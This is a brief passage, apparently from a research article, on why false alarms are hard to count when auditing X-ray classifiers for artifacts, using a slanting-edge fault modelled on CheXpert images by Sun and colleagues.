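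False alarms are also hard to count, because the original images may already contain artifacts. Sun and colleagues modelled their slanting edge on a fault they had seen in many CheXpert X-rays. If that fault is correlated with the diagnosis, an audit that flags it in the untouched X-rays would be right, but the trial would count it as a false alarm.
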